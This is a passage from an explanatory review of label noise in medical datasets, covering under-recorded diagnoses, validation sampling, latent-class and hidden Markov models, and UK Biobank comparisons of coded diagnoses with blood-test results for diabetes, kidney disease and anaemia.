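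If both clinics recorded 60% of their cases, the method would find all 1,000 missed cases from the same inputs. It therefore fails at B because it assumes that label noise depends only on the true class. The threshold is an average over both clinics, so it is too high for B, which under-records. Automatic cleaning would find most of the errors at the clinic with good records but few at B, which could widen the gap between them.

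### Checking a random sample

The alternative is to find out the correct labels for a few patients. Without checks, an analyst has to assume a sensitivity. At clinic B, the recorded rate is 6.75% and the true sensitivity is 45%. An analyst who assumed 55% would estimate the true rate at 6.75 / 0.55 = 12.3%, when it is 15%. More records would not reduce this error of 2.7 percentage points.

A random sample of checked patients gives an estimate with no such bias. If n patients are checked, the share who have the disease has a standard error of

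√(0.15 × 0.85 / n).

With about 170 patients, this is 2.7 points, the same size as the error from the wrong assumption. With 500 patients, it is 1.6 points. Checking a couple of hundred labels by hand may therefore be more useful than spending an afternoon debating the right sensitivity.

The unchecked records can make the estimate more precise. Instead of using only the true labels in the sample, the analyst starts from the recorded rate of the full dataset and adds the average correction:

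true rate ≈ recorded rate in all records + average of (true label − recorded label) in the checked sample.

If 41 of the 500 checked patients are missed cases, the average correction is 8.2 points and the estimate is 6.75% + 8.2% = 14.95%. Its standard error is 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 using the checked patients alone. Reaching 1.2 points without the records would take about 840 checked patients, because the sample would have to estimate the whole rate instead of only the errors in the records.

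Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference* when a model's predictions replace the recorded labels. A hospital might use a model to read a million scans, have radiologists check 500 of them at random, and add the average correction to the model's result. The estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, because the random sample measures their errors. Bad predictions can still make the estimate less precise. If clinic B's records also listed a false diagnosis for 10% of healthy patients, the standard error with 500 checks would be 1.8 points, larger than from the checks alone. Multiplying the predictions by a weight avoids this, because the weight can fall to zero when they are useless.

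Checking 500 patients at each clinic would also show which clinic has more disease, because the estimated difference would be about 5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.3.

### Training with a small checked sample

A hand-checked sample of 500 patients can be used to estimate how many cases clinic B misses overall, but not how many it misses among women over 70 with kidney disease. A prediction model needs that kind of detail. In *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, Tjandra and Wiens (2023) try to learn from the checked sample where labels tend to be wrong, then apply what they learn to the rest of the data.

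They use two networks. One predicts the true label from the features. The other sees the features and the recorded label, and predicts whether the recorded label is right. Training goes as follows:

1. Train both networks on the checked sample.
2. Train the first network on all the data. Each unchecked record counts in proportion to its estimated chance of being right, and groups with more errors get extra weight so that the network does not neglect them.
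3. Train the second network while holding the first fixed, so that it learns to trust labels that match the first network's predictions. The checked sample stays in the training data to stop it from distrusting every label.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3, then discard the second network.

Tjandra and Wiens tested this on simulated data and on four real prediction tasks. Two used intensive care records from MIMIC-III to predict acute respiratory failure and shock. The third used census data to predict income, and the fourth used court data to predict reoffending. In each case they treated the existing labels as true and added errors, usually to 20% of labels in the majority group and 40% in the minority group. All the methods they compared had access to the same checked labels.

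They scored each method on a combination of AUROC and how similar its error rates were across groups. For respiratory failure, their method scored 0.84 and the best alternative 0.81. Their method reached that score with a checked sample of just 2% of the training data, or about 250 intensive care stays, of which only about 11 would have involved respiratory failure.

Tjandra and Wiens varied the size of the sample from 1% to 15% of the training data, and performance dropped noticeably only at 3% or below. Their method's advantage on the real datasets was clearest with samples below 5%. With larger samples, an existing method that estimates how true labels turn into recorded ones did equally well.

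On the simulated data, they also varied the noise rate, keeping it 20 percentage points higher in the minority group. Most methods performed similarly until 40% of the minority group's labels were wrong. Above that, the new method performed best until 80% were wrong. Training on the checked sample alone gave the worst results of any version they tried, so the unchecked labels were useful despite their errors.

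However, the added errors suited the method. Tjandra and Wiens gave each example a score based on its features and flipped the label of every example that scored above a cut-off. Examples with the same features therefore had either all correct or all incorrect labels, and a network can learn to ignore the incorrect ones. Under-recording at a clinic is different because two patients with identical features may both be ill while only one has a diagnosis.

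Suppose the second network learned the exact chance that each record at the two clinics is labelled correctly, with the clinic again the only feature. At B, all 675 positive labels are correct, and so are 91% of the 9,325 negative ones. Weighted by these chances, the positives count as 675 and the negatives as 8,500, which gives a rate of 7.4%. The same calculation gives 9.1% at A, so the clinics are still in the wrong order. Giving B extra weight doesn't change its rate, because both of its counts are multiplied by the same number.

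Tjandra and Wiens prove that their weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on true labels. But the proof replaces each record's chance of being right with the average for its group, even though only negative records are ever wrong at the clinics. The checked sample, which stays in the training data, would pull the predictions towards the truth. A more direct remedy is to use the second network's estimates to change the labels. A negative record at B has an 8.8% chance of belonging to an ill patient, so it can count as 8.8% positive and 91.2% negative. This gives a rate of 15% at B.

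### When the checked records are not a random sample

All these calculations assume that every patient had the same chance of being checked, or at least a known chance, but researchers often check the patients who are easiest to check.

Suppose 2,000 of clinic B's patients visit often. They have 600 of the 1,500 true cases, and the clinic has recorded 75% of them. The other 8,000 patients have 900 cases, of which it has recorded only 25%. The overall sensitivity is still 45%. If reviewers check only the frequent visitors, they will conclude that the sensitivity is 75% and the true rate 6.75 / 0.75 = 9%. That is below clinic A's 10%, so the check would seem to confirm the wrong ranking. (Adding the average correction gives 14.25%, which is nearly right, but only because the share of patients with a missed diagnosis happens to be similar in the two groups.)

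*Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (Shen, Isenberg and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using a long-running study of dementia in members of Kaiser Permanente Washington. Doctors had assessed all 5,669 participants for Alzheimer's disease, but only an autopsy can confirm the diagnosis, and 837 participants had one. Those participants were generally older and sicker, and doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's in 38% of them, compared with 19% of the full group.

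The researchers first simulated 5,000 people, of whom about 850 had a checked outcome, and estimated how much an exposure raised the risk of disease. When the checked people were a random sample, every method was right on average. When they were not, methods that ignored the selection were off by about 30% of the true effect. Weighting each checked person by the inverse of their chance of selection removed the bias. Weighting works only if the data include everything that affects both who gets checked and who has the disease, and if everyone has some chance of selection, so it cannot correct a sample that contains only frequent visitors.

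In the real data, allowing for selection made little difference. The corrected estimates of how much high blood pressure raises the risk of Alzheimer's ranged from 3 to 8 percentage points, and chance could explain the differences between them. The estimate from doctors' diagnoses alone was much closer to zero.

But the study's own figures cast doubt on part of the correction. Against the autopsies, the doctors' diagnoses had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 76%, and the method applies these rates to everyone. At that specificity, 24% of people without the disease would have a diagnosis. Only 19% of the full group had one, so the specificity must be higher among people who did not have an autopsy. The method divides the effect seen in the diagnoses by 0.43 (0.67 + 0.76 − 1). If the true specificity is higher and the sensitivity is about the same, this divisor is too small and the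 corrected effect is too large.

### When the checkers repeat the original error

Checking a random sample by hand won't reveal mistakes in the original records if the checkers make the same ones. For example, reviewers usually check a diagnosis code by reading the patient's chart, which catches a code that someone forgot to enter but not a disease that nobody looked for.

Suppose a third of the 825 missed cases at clinic B appear in the doctors' notes, and the rest were never tested. Reviewers who read 500 random charts would find missed cases in about 2.75% of them and estimate the true rate at 9.5%, which would again place B below A. The standard error would be 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for a check that finds every case, so the wrong estimate would also look more precise.

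In the autopsies, a third of the people whose brains showed Alzheimer's disease had no clinical diagnosis of it, and reviewers who relied on the doctors' conclusions would have called those records correct. Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. The review *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies of medical labelling found disagreement between experts, or between one expert's repeated judgements, in 5% to 40% of cases.

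The same concern applies when language models check labels. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports correcting 221 of 4,308 answers in English question sets before translating them into Korean. One language model reviewed each correction, a second checked that review, and both had to agree. Agreement is good evidence if the two models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may make the same ones. Similarly, two doctors who read the same incomplete chart can agree on a wrong diagnosis. Finding the patients that clinic B never tested requires new evidence, for instance from inviting a random sample of patients for a blood test.

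## Modelling undiagnosed kidney disease as a hidden state

A clinic that cannot test a random sample of its patients can still build a noise model, which describes how true labels become recorded ones. The model estimates error rates along with the risk of disease, whereas the correction for breast cancer recurrence needed the error rates to be known already. This requires information that the recorded labels don't contain. A recent model of kidney disease gets it from routine test results and the stage of the disease at diagnosis.

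### Where the missing information can come from

Clinic B's true rate is not *identifiable*, because different combinations of true rate and sensitivity predict exactly the same records. The recorded rate of 6.75% fits a true rate of 15% with a sensitivity of 45%, 10% with 67.5%, or 7.5% with 90%. Depending on which pair is right, B's true rate is higher than clinic A's, the same, or lower.

Patients whose true label is certain, known as *anchor points*, could resolve this. If a specialist hospital has confirmed the disease in 200 of B's patients, and B's records show it in 90 of them, then B's sensitivity is about 45% and the true rate of disease among its patients is about 15%. This works only if B records the disease as reliably in other patients as in those it refers to specialists.

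Enough independent labellers can also supply the information. When two doctors each label every patient, there are four possible patterns of answers. Their frequencies must sum to one, so the data provide three numbers, but there are five unknowns: the true rate of disease, and each doctor's sensitivity and specificity. With a third doctor, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. Equal counts do not guarantee a unique solution, but *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) draws on a theorem that three independent and informative labels are enough.

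A third option is to assume that some features affect the disease but not the recording, or the reverse. Suppose age affects only the risk of disease, distance from the clinic affects only the chance that a diseased patient is diagnosed (the sensitivity), and there are no false positives. Comparing the diagnosis rates of old and young patients who live equally far away then gives the ratio of their true risks, and comparing near and distant patients of the same age gives the ratio of their sensitivities. The actual risks and sensitivities remain unknown, because doubling every sensitivity and halving every risk would leave the diagnosis rates unchanged. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits the features in a similar way and also treats labels that look reliable as correct, which helps to determine the actual values.

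### A matrix of error rates

In machine learning, the usual noise model is a table of error rates called a *transition matrix*. For a yes/no label it has four entries.

| | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | s | 1 − s |
| Truly negative | f | 1 − f |

During training, the predictor estimates each patient's true risk, p. The matrix converts this to a recorded risk, sp + f(1 − p), which the training loss compares with the recorded label. After training, developers discard the matrix and use the predictor alone. If the matrix is right for every patient, a flexible predictor's estimates approach the true risk as the data grow.

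Under class-dependent noise, a problem with K classes has K² error rates to estimate. Under feature-dependent noise, each of these rates becomes a function of the inputs, as *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out. Most methods therefore assume class-dependent noise. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls this assumption standard and notes that it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between examples.

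A single matrix would not work for the two clinics. Together they record 63% of their true cases, and a matrix with that sensitivity would give estimated true rates of 14.3% for A and 10.7% for B. The average would be correct, but A would still be wrongly ranked above B.

Estimating the matrix from the recorded labels can make the results worse. A common method treats the examples with the highest predicted probabilities as anchor points. Suppose, as before, that the features include a test result that shows exactly who is ill. The highest probability of a positive record is then 90%, for ill patients at clinic A. If the developers take 90% as the sensitivity everywhere, they will estimate B's true rate at 7.5%, half the correct figure.

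Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, let the matrix vary between examples but assume that similar examples have similar error rates. They report better results than earlier methods on four artificial datasets and two real ones. The assumption limits how quickly error rates can change from one example to the next, but it does not determine their level. At clinic B, a sensitivity of 45% for everyone would satisfy it just as well as 90% for everyone.

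### Labellers who share a mistake

The *Dawid–Skene model*, which dates from 1979, estimates the accuracy of several labellers without any true labels. Let π be the share of true positives. The probability of a particular pattern of labels is

π × (product of each labeller's chance of giving that label to a true positive) + (1 − π) × (product of each labeller's chance of giving it to a true negative).

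Fitting the model means finding the values of π and of each labeller's sensitivity and specificity that make the observed patterns most probable. Labellers who often disagree with the rest get less weight.

This can work much better than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Two of the twelve were wrong more often than right. When three annotators labelled each item, the model recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. In a related simulation without the two bad annotators, the model's advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

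The formula multiplies the labellers' probabilities because it assumes that their errors are independent given the true label. Suppose three coders at clinic B read the same charts and all miss the same undiagnosed patients. They agree on every patient, marking 6.75% as positive. The model fits these labels perfectly with an error rate of zero for each coder and a true rate of 6.75%.

Medical tests can share errors too, for instance when several detect the same antibodies. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four related blood tests and one laboratory culture, with 500 patients in each of 1,000 runs. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, the independence model's 95% intervals contained the culture's true specificity in only 8.3% of runs. The intervals from a model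 that allowed for shared errors did so in 96.9%. The independence model underestimated the culture's specificity, probably because four negative blood tests made an infected patient look healthy, so a correct positive culture looked like a false positive.

Adding more patients doesn't solve this. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that the independence model's bias barely changed when they increased the sample from 2,000 to 5,000. Poor fit isn't a reliable warning of bias either. In a scenario based on HIV tests, the independence model fitted badly but still estimated the tests' accuracy correctly.

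Adding more labellers may not help either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that assumes judges' errors are independent can keep mislabelling a fixed share of items however many judges there are, even if each judge is right more often than wrong. In one of the paper's experiments, six language models judged whether passages answered a question. A weighted vote that assumed independence was 82% accurate, while a model that allowed for related errors was 90% accurate.

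One remedy is to set some of the true labels in advance. *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual benchmark, does this with a subset of items that five people each labelled. This fails if all five share the error.

### A regression that estimates its own error rates

Most medical datasets have only one recorded diagnosis per patient. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, fit a model to such data in which the error rates depend on the patient's features. It consists of three logistic regressions, which make the log odds of an event a weighted sum of features:

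- log odds of p = b₀ + b₁x
- log odds of s = c₀ + c₁z
- log odds of f = d₀ + d₁z

Here x stands for the features that affect the disease and z for those that affect recording. A feature can appear in both. The recorded risk is q = sp + f(1 − p), as before, and the log-likelihood is the sum of log q over patients with a positive record and log(1 − q) over the rest.

The true label is a latent variable, as it was for the untested patients in Chang and Wiens's method, and expectation-maximisation can again fit the model:

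1. Choose starting values for all the weights.
2. Calculate each patient's probability w of truly having the disease. For a positive record it is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). For a negative record it is (1 − s)p / ((1 − s)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)).
3. Refit the regression for p, using w as the outcome.
4. Refit the regression for s, using the recorded label as the outcome and giving each patient the weight w.
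5. Refit the regression for f in the same way, with weight 1 − w.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the estimates settle.

With data from clinic B alone and no other features, these steps cannot determine the true rate and the sensitivity. Assuming no false positives, they return their starting values whether they start from a true rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 45% or from a true rate of 7.5% and a sensitivity of 90%.

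The formula is also ambiguous about which hidden group is sick. A true rate of 15%, a sensitivity of 45% and no false positives fit the records exactly as well as a true rate of 85%, a sensitivity of zero and a false positive rate of 45%. Hochstedler Webb and Wells choose between two such solutions by requiring sensitivity and specificity to sum to more than one.

They describe this as the only assumption their method relies on, but it also relies on risk following a logistic curve. Suppose the odds of disease double with each step up a risk score, and a group has a recorded risk of 22.5%. If sensitivity is 45%, the group's true risk is 50%, and the recorded risk one step higher is 30%. If sensitivity is 90%, the true risk is 25%, and the recorded risk one step higher is 36%. The data can distinguish 30% from 36%. But for a group with a recorded risk of 0.9%, the same two sensitivities give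 recorded risks of 1.76% and 1.78% one step higher, and telling them apart would take millions of patients. Even then, the answer would depend on the curve having exactly the right shape.

The method did well in simulations that matched its assumptions. With 1,000 people per dataset, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 88%, its estimate of the main effect was off by 5% on average, compared with 20% for a method that assumed no false positives. But about 65% of the simulated people had the disease, so the data covered the informative part of the curve.

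Hochstedler Webb and Wells also applied it to a US survey in which 640 of 12,731 people, or 5.0%, reported having had a heart attack. They estimated that the true rate was 5% and that the reports had a sensitivity of 76.3% for men and 59.1% for women, with specificities of 94.4% and 97.1%. These estimates imply that between 5.7% and 9.1% of people would report a heart attack, depending on the mix of men and women, which is more than the 5.0% who did. A Bayesian version of the same model found no clear difference in sensitivity between the sexes. Doctors may well miss more heart attacks in women, as other research suggests, but this analysis is weak evidence of how many.

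### Three stages of kidney disease

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the medical record. Chronic kidney disease worsens over time and has no symptoms early on, so a doctor who doesn't order a urine test will usually miss it. Doctors test people with diabetes much more often than other people. A model trained on recorded diagnoses will therefore underestimate risk more for people without diabetes than for people with it.

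The researchers use a *hidden Markov model*, in which a person moves through a series of hidden states. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state affects what an observer sees. Here the states are no disease, early disease and late disease, and each time step is six months. The first matrix gives the chance of moving between states, where h depends on the person's features and g is the same for everyone.

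| Stage now | No disease next | Early next | Late next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1 − h | h | 0 |
| Early | 0 | 1 − g | g |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second matrix describes what appears in the record. Only tests reveal the hidden stage, and the model does not allow for test errors.

| Stage now | Negative test | Early diagnosis | Late diagnosis | No test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | r₀ | 0 | 0 | 1 − r₀ |
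| Early | 0 | r₁ | 0 | 1 − r₁ |
| Late | 0 | 0 | r₂ | 1 − r₂ |

The testing rates r₀ and r₁ differ between groups, but r₂ does not, on the assumption that late disease causes signs that doctors notice in anyone. Follow-up stops at diagnosis.

The stage at diagnosis helps the model estimate how often doctors test. Suppose 10% of people with early disease progress in each period. If doctors test 10% of them per period, about 53% of cases will eventually get an early diagnosis. If doctors test only 5%, about 34% will. A group with many late diagnoses has therefore probably had few tests. But a group whose disease progresses at 21% per period would also have about 34% early diagnoses, even if doctors tested 10% per period. The model can separate the two explanations only because it assumes that the disease progresses equally fast in every group.

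To fit the model, the researchers calculate how probable each person's test history is, adding up over all the stages the person might have passed through:

1. Start with the probability of each stage at the beginning of follow-up.
2. Multiply each probability by the chance that someone at that stage would have the recorded result. The sum is the probability of that result.
3. Divide by the sum, which gives updated probabilities for the stages.
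4. Use the first matrix to move the probabilities forward six months, then return to step 2.

An optimiser then adjusts the parameters to maximise the probability of everyone's histories. A person might have a 95% chance of no disease, 4% of early disease and 1% of late disease, with testing rates of 2.5%, 10% and 30% in those states. If no test takes place, the chance of no disease rises to 95.6%. Not being tested is therefore slight evidence of health, and weaker evidence in a group that doctors rarely test.

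### Filling in the missed diagnoses

The fitted model can estimate how likely each person would have been to get a diagnosis if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored *reference group*. The researchers use these probabilities to draw new outcomes at random for undiagnosed people outside the reference group. They leave all other outcomes unchanged.

Before drawing new outcomes for the undiagnosed people, the researchers rescale the probabilities to add up to the number of missing diagnoses. Suppose an undertested group has 200 diagnoses, and the model predicts 300 at the reference testing rate. The draws should add 100 diagnoses. If the undiagnosed people's probabilities add up to 150, the researchers multiply each by two thirds. They then train an ordinary logistic regression on the new outcomes.

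This regression estimates the chance of a diagnosis at the reference group's testing rate, not the chance of having the disease. If doctors miss cases in the reference group too, the corrected predictions still underestimate the risk of disease. In the kidney study, the model estimated that a fifth of people with both diabetes and kidney disease had no diagnosis after five years. The method aims to make the labels comparable across groups and does not try to find every case. This target is easier to estimate than true disease, but a doctor who reads the output as the risk of having kidney disease will be misled.

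### Simulated patients

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues ran 200 simulations, each following 50,000 people over ten periods. A fifth of the people belonged to a group that doctors tested half as often in early disease. They then scored each prediction model on new simulated people, all tested at the reference rates. The table gives the *observed-to-expected ratio* they report for the undertested group. This is the number of diagnoses divided by the number predicted, and it equals 1 when the predictions are right on average.

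| Simulation | Uncorrected model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Tests miss 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in the undertested group | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Doctors had already missed cases before follow-up began | 1.25 | 1.01 |

The corrected figure in the first row comes from the paper's abstract, but the paper's detailed results give 1.01. Removing the group from the uncorrected model's inputs hardly helped. The ratio was still 1.30 when all assumptions held.

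The correction reduced the error in all four scenarios, but with imperfect tests the model estimated that 65% of early cases progress per period, when the true figure was 10%. When the disease progressed faster in the undertested group, at 13% per period instead of 10%, the corrected model predicted too many diagnoses because the method attributed the late diagnoses to even less testing.

Within the undertested group, the AUROC was about 0.70 for every model. The correction raised predictions to the right level but did not improve the ranking of people within that group. It can still change how they rank against people in the other group.

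### Kidney disease in UK Biobank

The researchers then used UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, with linked records from their family doctors. Of 123,460 people without diagnosed kidney disease at the start, 3,524 were diagnosed within five years, about four fifths of them at a late stage.

Diabetes had by far the largest effect on testing, multiplying the odds of a urine test in any six months by 10.36 (95% confidence interval 9.80 to 11.02), compared with 2.78 for high blood pressure. Women had 0.69 times the odds of men. These estimates are more reliable than the estimated number of missed cases because they rest largely on negative tests, which appear directly in the records. To link the two sets of estimates, the model assumes that doctors test people with early disease at the same rate as similar people with none. This assumption is reasonable for a disease without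 early symptoms, and the fitting did not converge without it.

For the reference group, the researchers chose White men with diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease who lived outside the most deprived areas. The printed formula sets all of these indicators to zero, which would mean people without the three diseases, but the higher corrected risks fit the text's description better. Under the fitted weights, a 57-year-old man in this group has about a 33% chance of a urine test in any six months, compared with 1.4% for a man of the same age and background without the three diseases. The corrected labels therefore correspond to a health service that would test the second man more than twenty times as often as the real service does.

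Using the reference group's testing rate would mean less testing for some non-White people and some people in the most deprived areas, because the model estimated that doctors tested these groups more often than others with the same recorded conditions. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest that other illnesses may explain the difference, and that users could leave out ethnicity and deprivation when changing the testing rate.

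Among people without diabetes, the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.55 for the uncorrected model and 1.01 for the corrected one. The "observed" diagnoses include new ones that the hidden Markov model generated. For the whole population, the uncorrected ratio was 1.51, so the hidden Markov model had added roughly 1,800 diagnoses to the 3,524 real ones.

A ratio near 1 was almost guaranteed. A logistic regression with a constant term predicts the same total number of cases as the data it was fitted to. If diabetes is one of its inputs, the totals also match among people with diabetes and among people without it. The corrected regression was fitted to the new outcomes, so its totals matched theirs. The uncorrected regression would likewise have had a ratio close to 1 against the recorded diagnoses. The researchers repeated the procedure on resampled data to allow for overfitting, but each repetition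 still generated its own outcomes. The improvement from 1.55 to 1.01 therefore shows that the regression reproduced the hidden Markov model's estimates, but it is not evidence that those estimates are right.

The simulation is a better test because its outcomes came from known testing rates, not from the fitted model. For the real patients, the model estimated that early disease takes about four years to become late disease, and that a little over half of cases had been diagnosed by the end of follow-up. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues report that both estimates agree with published studies. But both are averages over the whole population, so they provide little evidence about whether the model added the right number of cases among people without diabetes.

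Another reason for doubt is that the model treats a normal urine result as proof that a person has no kidney disease. Doctors can also diagnose the disease from a blood test of how well the kidneys filter, and some people with poor filtration have normal urine. In the simulation with imperfect tests, the correction removed only about two fifths of the error.

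## Recorded diagnoses and blood tests compared in UK Biobank

The hidden Markov model had to infer missed kidney disease from patterns of testing. UK Biobank, however, took blood from its volunteers when they joined, between 2006 and 2010, and tested it whether or not a doctor saw any reason to. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants for diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. It shows which diagnoses were missing from the records and how much worse a model performs when it learns from the recorded ones.

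### How many diagnoses were missing

Jeong and colleagues looked for *disease-range values*, meaning results beyond a diagnostic threshold. For diabetes, this was an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months) of at least 48 mmol/mol. For kidney disease, two blood markers both had to show poor filtration. For anaemia, haemoglobin had to be below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. Participants counted as having a record of the condition if they had a diagnosis code, a relevant prescription, or a self-reported diagnosis or medicine.

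| Condition | In the disease range | No record at enrolment | Share of these with a record five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6,663 | 1,245 (19%) | 81% |
| Kidney disease | 1,967 | 628 (32%) | 55% |
| Anaemia | 7,600 | 4,694 (62%) | 31% |

The kidney figure is close to that in a national audit of England and Wales, where roughly 30% of cases had no code, according to *Association between practice coding of chronic kidney disease (CKD) in primary care*. The share without a code can be far higher in other health systems. In the Japanese clinics studied in *First-time diagnosis and referral practices for individuals with CKD*, 98.4% of patients had no code 90 days after meeting the criteria.

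In *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay*, Young, McGovern and colleagues (2022) had already measured the delay in diagnosing diabetes in the same cohort. UK Biobank did not send the HbA1c results to participants or their doctors, so the enrolment test could not itself prompt a diagnosis. The median delay was 2.2 years, counting an abnormal result in the doctor's own records as a diagnosis.

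Jeong and colleagues did not count abnormal results as recorded diagnoses, because developers usually build labels from codes and prescriptions. This choice matters a great deal for kidney disease and anaemia. Family doctors later retested 85% to 97% of the people without a record, depending on the condition. Within a year of a first abnormal result, 81% of people with diabetes-range values had a record, but only 37% with kidney-range values and 38% with anaemia-range values did. More testing alone would therefore not repair these labels, although it might where doctors never order the test.

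A missing code is not always a mistake either. Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease*, point out that a doctor may know about a patient's kidney disease but have a good reason not to code it, such as the patient being terminally ill. Just over half of the anaemia values were also borderline, within 0.5 g/dL of the threshold. Among people without a record, 23% of those in this band had one within five years, compared with 54% of those at least 2 g/dL below the threshold. Doctors evidently pay attention to severity, but nearly half of these more severe cases still had no record after five years.

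### Whose diagnoses were missing

Jeong and colleagues then estimated the recording propensity by training a model to predict which people with disease-range values already had a record. The model used 115 features, such as age, sex and recent contact with doctors. If every case had the same chance of a record, the AUROC would be about 0.5. It was 0.88 for diabetes, 0.70 for kidney disease and 0.67 for anaemia. Among participants with diabetes-range values, 20% of the tenth with the lowest predicted propensity had a record, compared with 98% of the highest tenth.

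The diabetes figure probably overstates how well anyone could predict a *future* diagnosis, because the regular tests and prescriptions that people with known diabetes receive are partly a result of being diagnosed. Among participants with blood results in the diabetes range, 99% of those who had an HbA1c test in the year before enrolment had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 39% of the others. A model trained on records can use this difference whether the testing led to the diagnosis or followed from it.

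Jeong and colleagues found that disadvantaged groups in UK Biobank had fewer missing diagnoses of anaemia, although such groups are usually expected to have more. By contrast, *Uncoded chronic kidney disease prevalence in secondary care*, an audit of hospital patients, found that codes for kidney disease were generally more common among less deprived patients. *Sociodemographic characteristics and longitudinal progression of multimorbidity* notes that kidney function tests are less common in minority ethnic groups.

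| Participants with anaemia-range values | Record at enrolment | Of the rest, record within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Least deprived fifth | 34% | 25% |
| Most deprived fifth | 45% | 36% |
| White | 36% | 30% |
| Non-white | 57% | 44% |

Severity does not explain these differences, which barely changed after adjusting for it. Among people without a record, the median haemoglobin was 0.4 g/dL below the threshold in all four groups. Inherited conditions such as sickle-cell disease count as anaemia in the records and are more common in non-white participants, but removing their codes narrowed the five-year ethnic gap only from 14 percentage points to 11.

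The reason is unknown. Patients in these groups may have seen doctors more often for other illnesses, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found more kidney testing in some of them. But the adjusted analysis already accounted for whether a person had a haemoglobin test in the previous year. A developer who assumed that anaemia was under-recorded in deprived and non-white patients, and raised their predicted risk to compensate, would have made the error worse.

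### Four labels for the same people

Jeong and colleagues tested how much these errors harm *case finding* (choosing whom to test among people without a diagnosis). They trained models on four labels.

| Label | Who counts as positive | Who is in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Anyone with a record at enrolment | Everyone |
| Combined | Anyone with a record or a disease-range value | Everyone |
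| Measured | Anyone with a disease-range value | People without a record |
| Incident | Anyone who gets a first record within one, two or five years | People without a record |

Every model used the same 627 features from before enrolment, covering demographics, use of health care and the past year's codes. The models did not use the enrolment results or codes showing that a doctor had ordered one of the same tests. The researchers scored people who had no recorded diagnosis and were not in the training data, selected the 10% with the highest scores, and counted how many had a test result in the disease range.

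The next table gives the number of cases per 1,000 people tested, using gradient boosting, a flexible method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

| Training label | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random testing) | 7.5 | 3.7 | 30.5 |
| Recorded | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Combined | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
| Incident, five years | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
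| Measured | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

Models trained on the recorded label found 26% fewer cases of diabetes than models trained on the measured label, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia. None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. Training on recorded diagnoses was still much better than using no model. Even with the measured label, testing the top 10% missed most cases, finding 27% of the diabetes cases, 46% of the kidney cases and 30% of the anaemia cases.

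Missing positives account for only part of the loss. About 24,300 people had a record of anaemia, but only 2,906 (12%) had low haemoglobin at enrolment. Most of the others had presumably recovered or responded to treatment. The recorded label is therefore also a proxy, because it marks people who have ever had anaemia, while case finding is meant to identify people who have it now.

The combined label helps separate the two problems because it adds every missing positive but keeps the old positives. It closed about 70% of the gap for diabetes, 43% for anaemia and 28% for kidney disease. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from training on people's medical history when the task concerns people who have no such history.

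The gap also remains when borderline results are excluded. When Jeong and colleagues counted only people with haemoglobin below 11 g/dL, the recorded label identified 48% fewer people than the measured label. For an HbA1c of at least 53 mmol/mol, it identified 32% fewer.

### Linear and flexible models

Logistic regression models trained on recorded diagnoses found 22% fewer cases of diabetes and 21% fewer cases of anaemia than models trained on measurements. There was no difference for kidney disease, because the model trained on measurements did badly, with only about 500 positive examples and 512 columns of rarely used codes to fit. Without those columns, its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81, and the model trained on recorded diagnoses then found 17% fewer cases than it did.

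With recorded labels and all the features, boosting found slightly more cases than logistic regression for every condition, for example 64.7 per 1,000 against 59.7 for anaemia. Boosting did lose more in percentage terms from using recorded labels instead of correct ones, as one might expect of a flexible model that can learn regular label errors in more detail. But its gap was wider because it gained more from correct labels, with which it found 91.6 anaemia cases per 1,000 against 75.4 for logistic regression.

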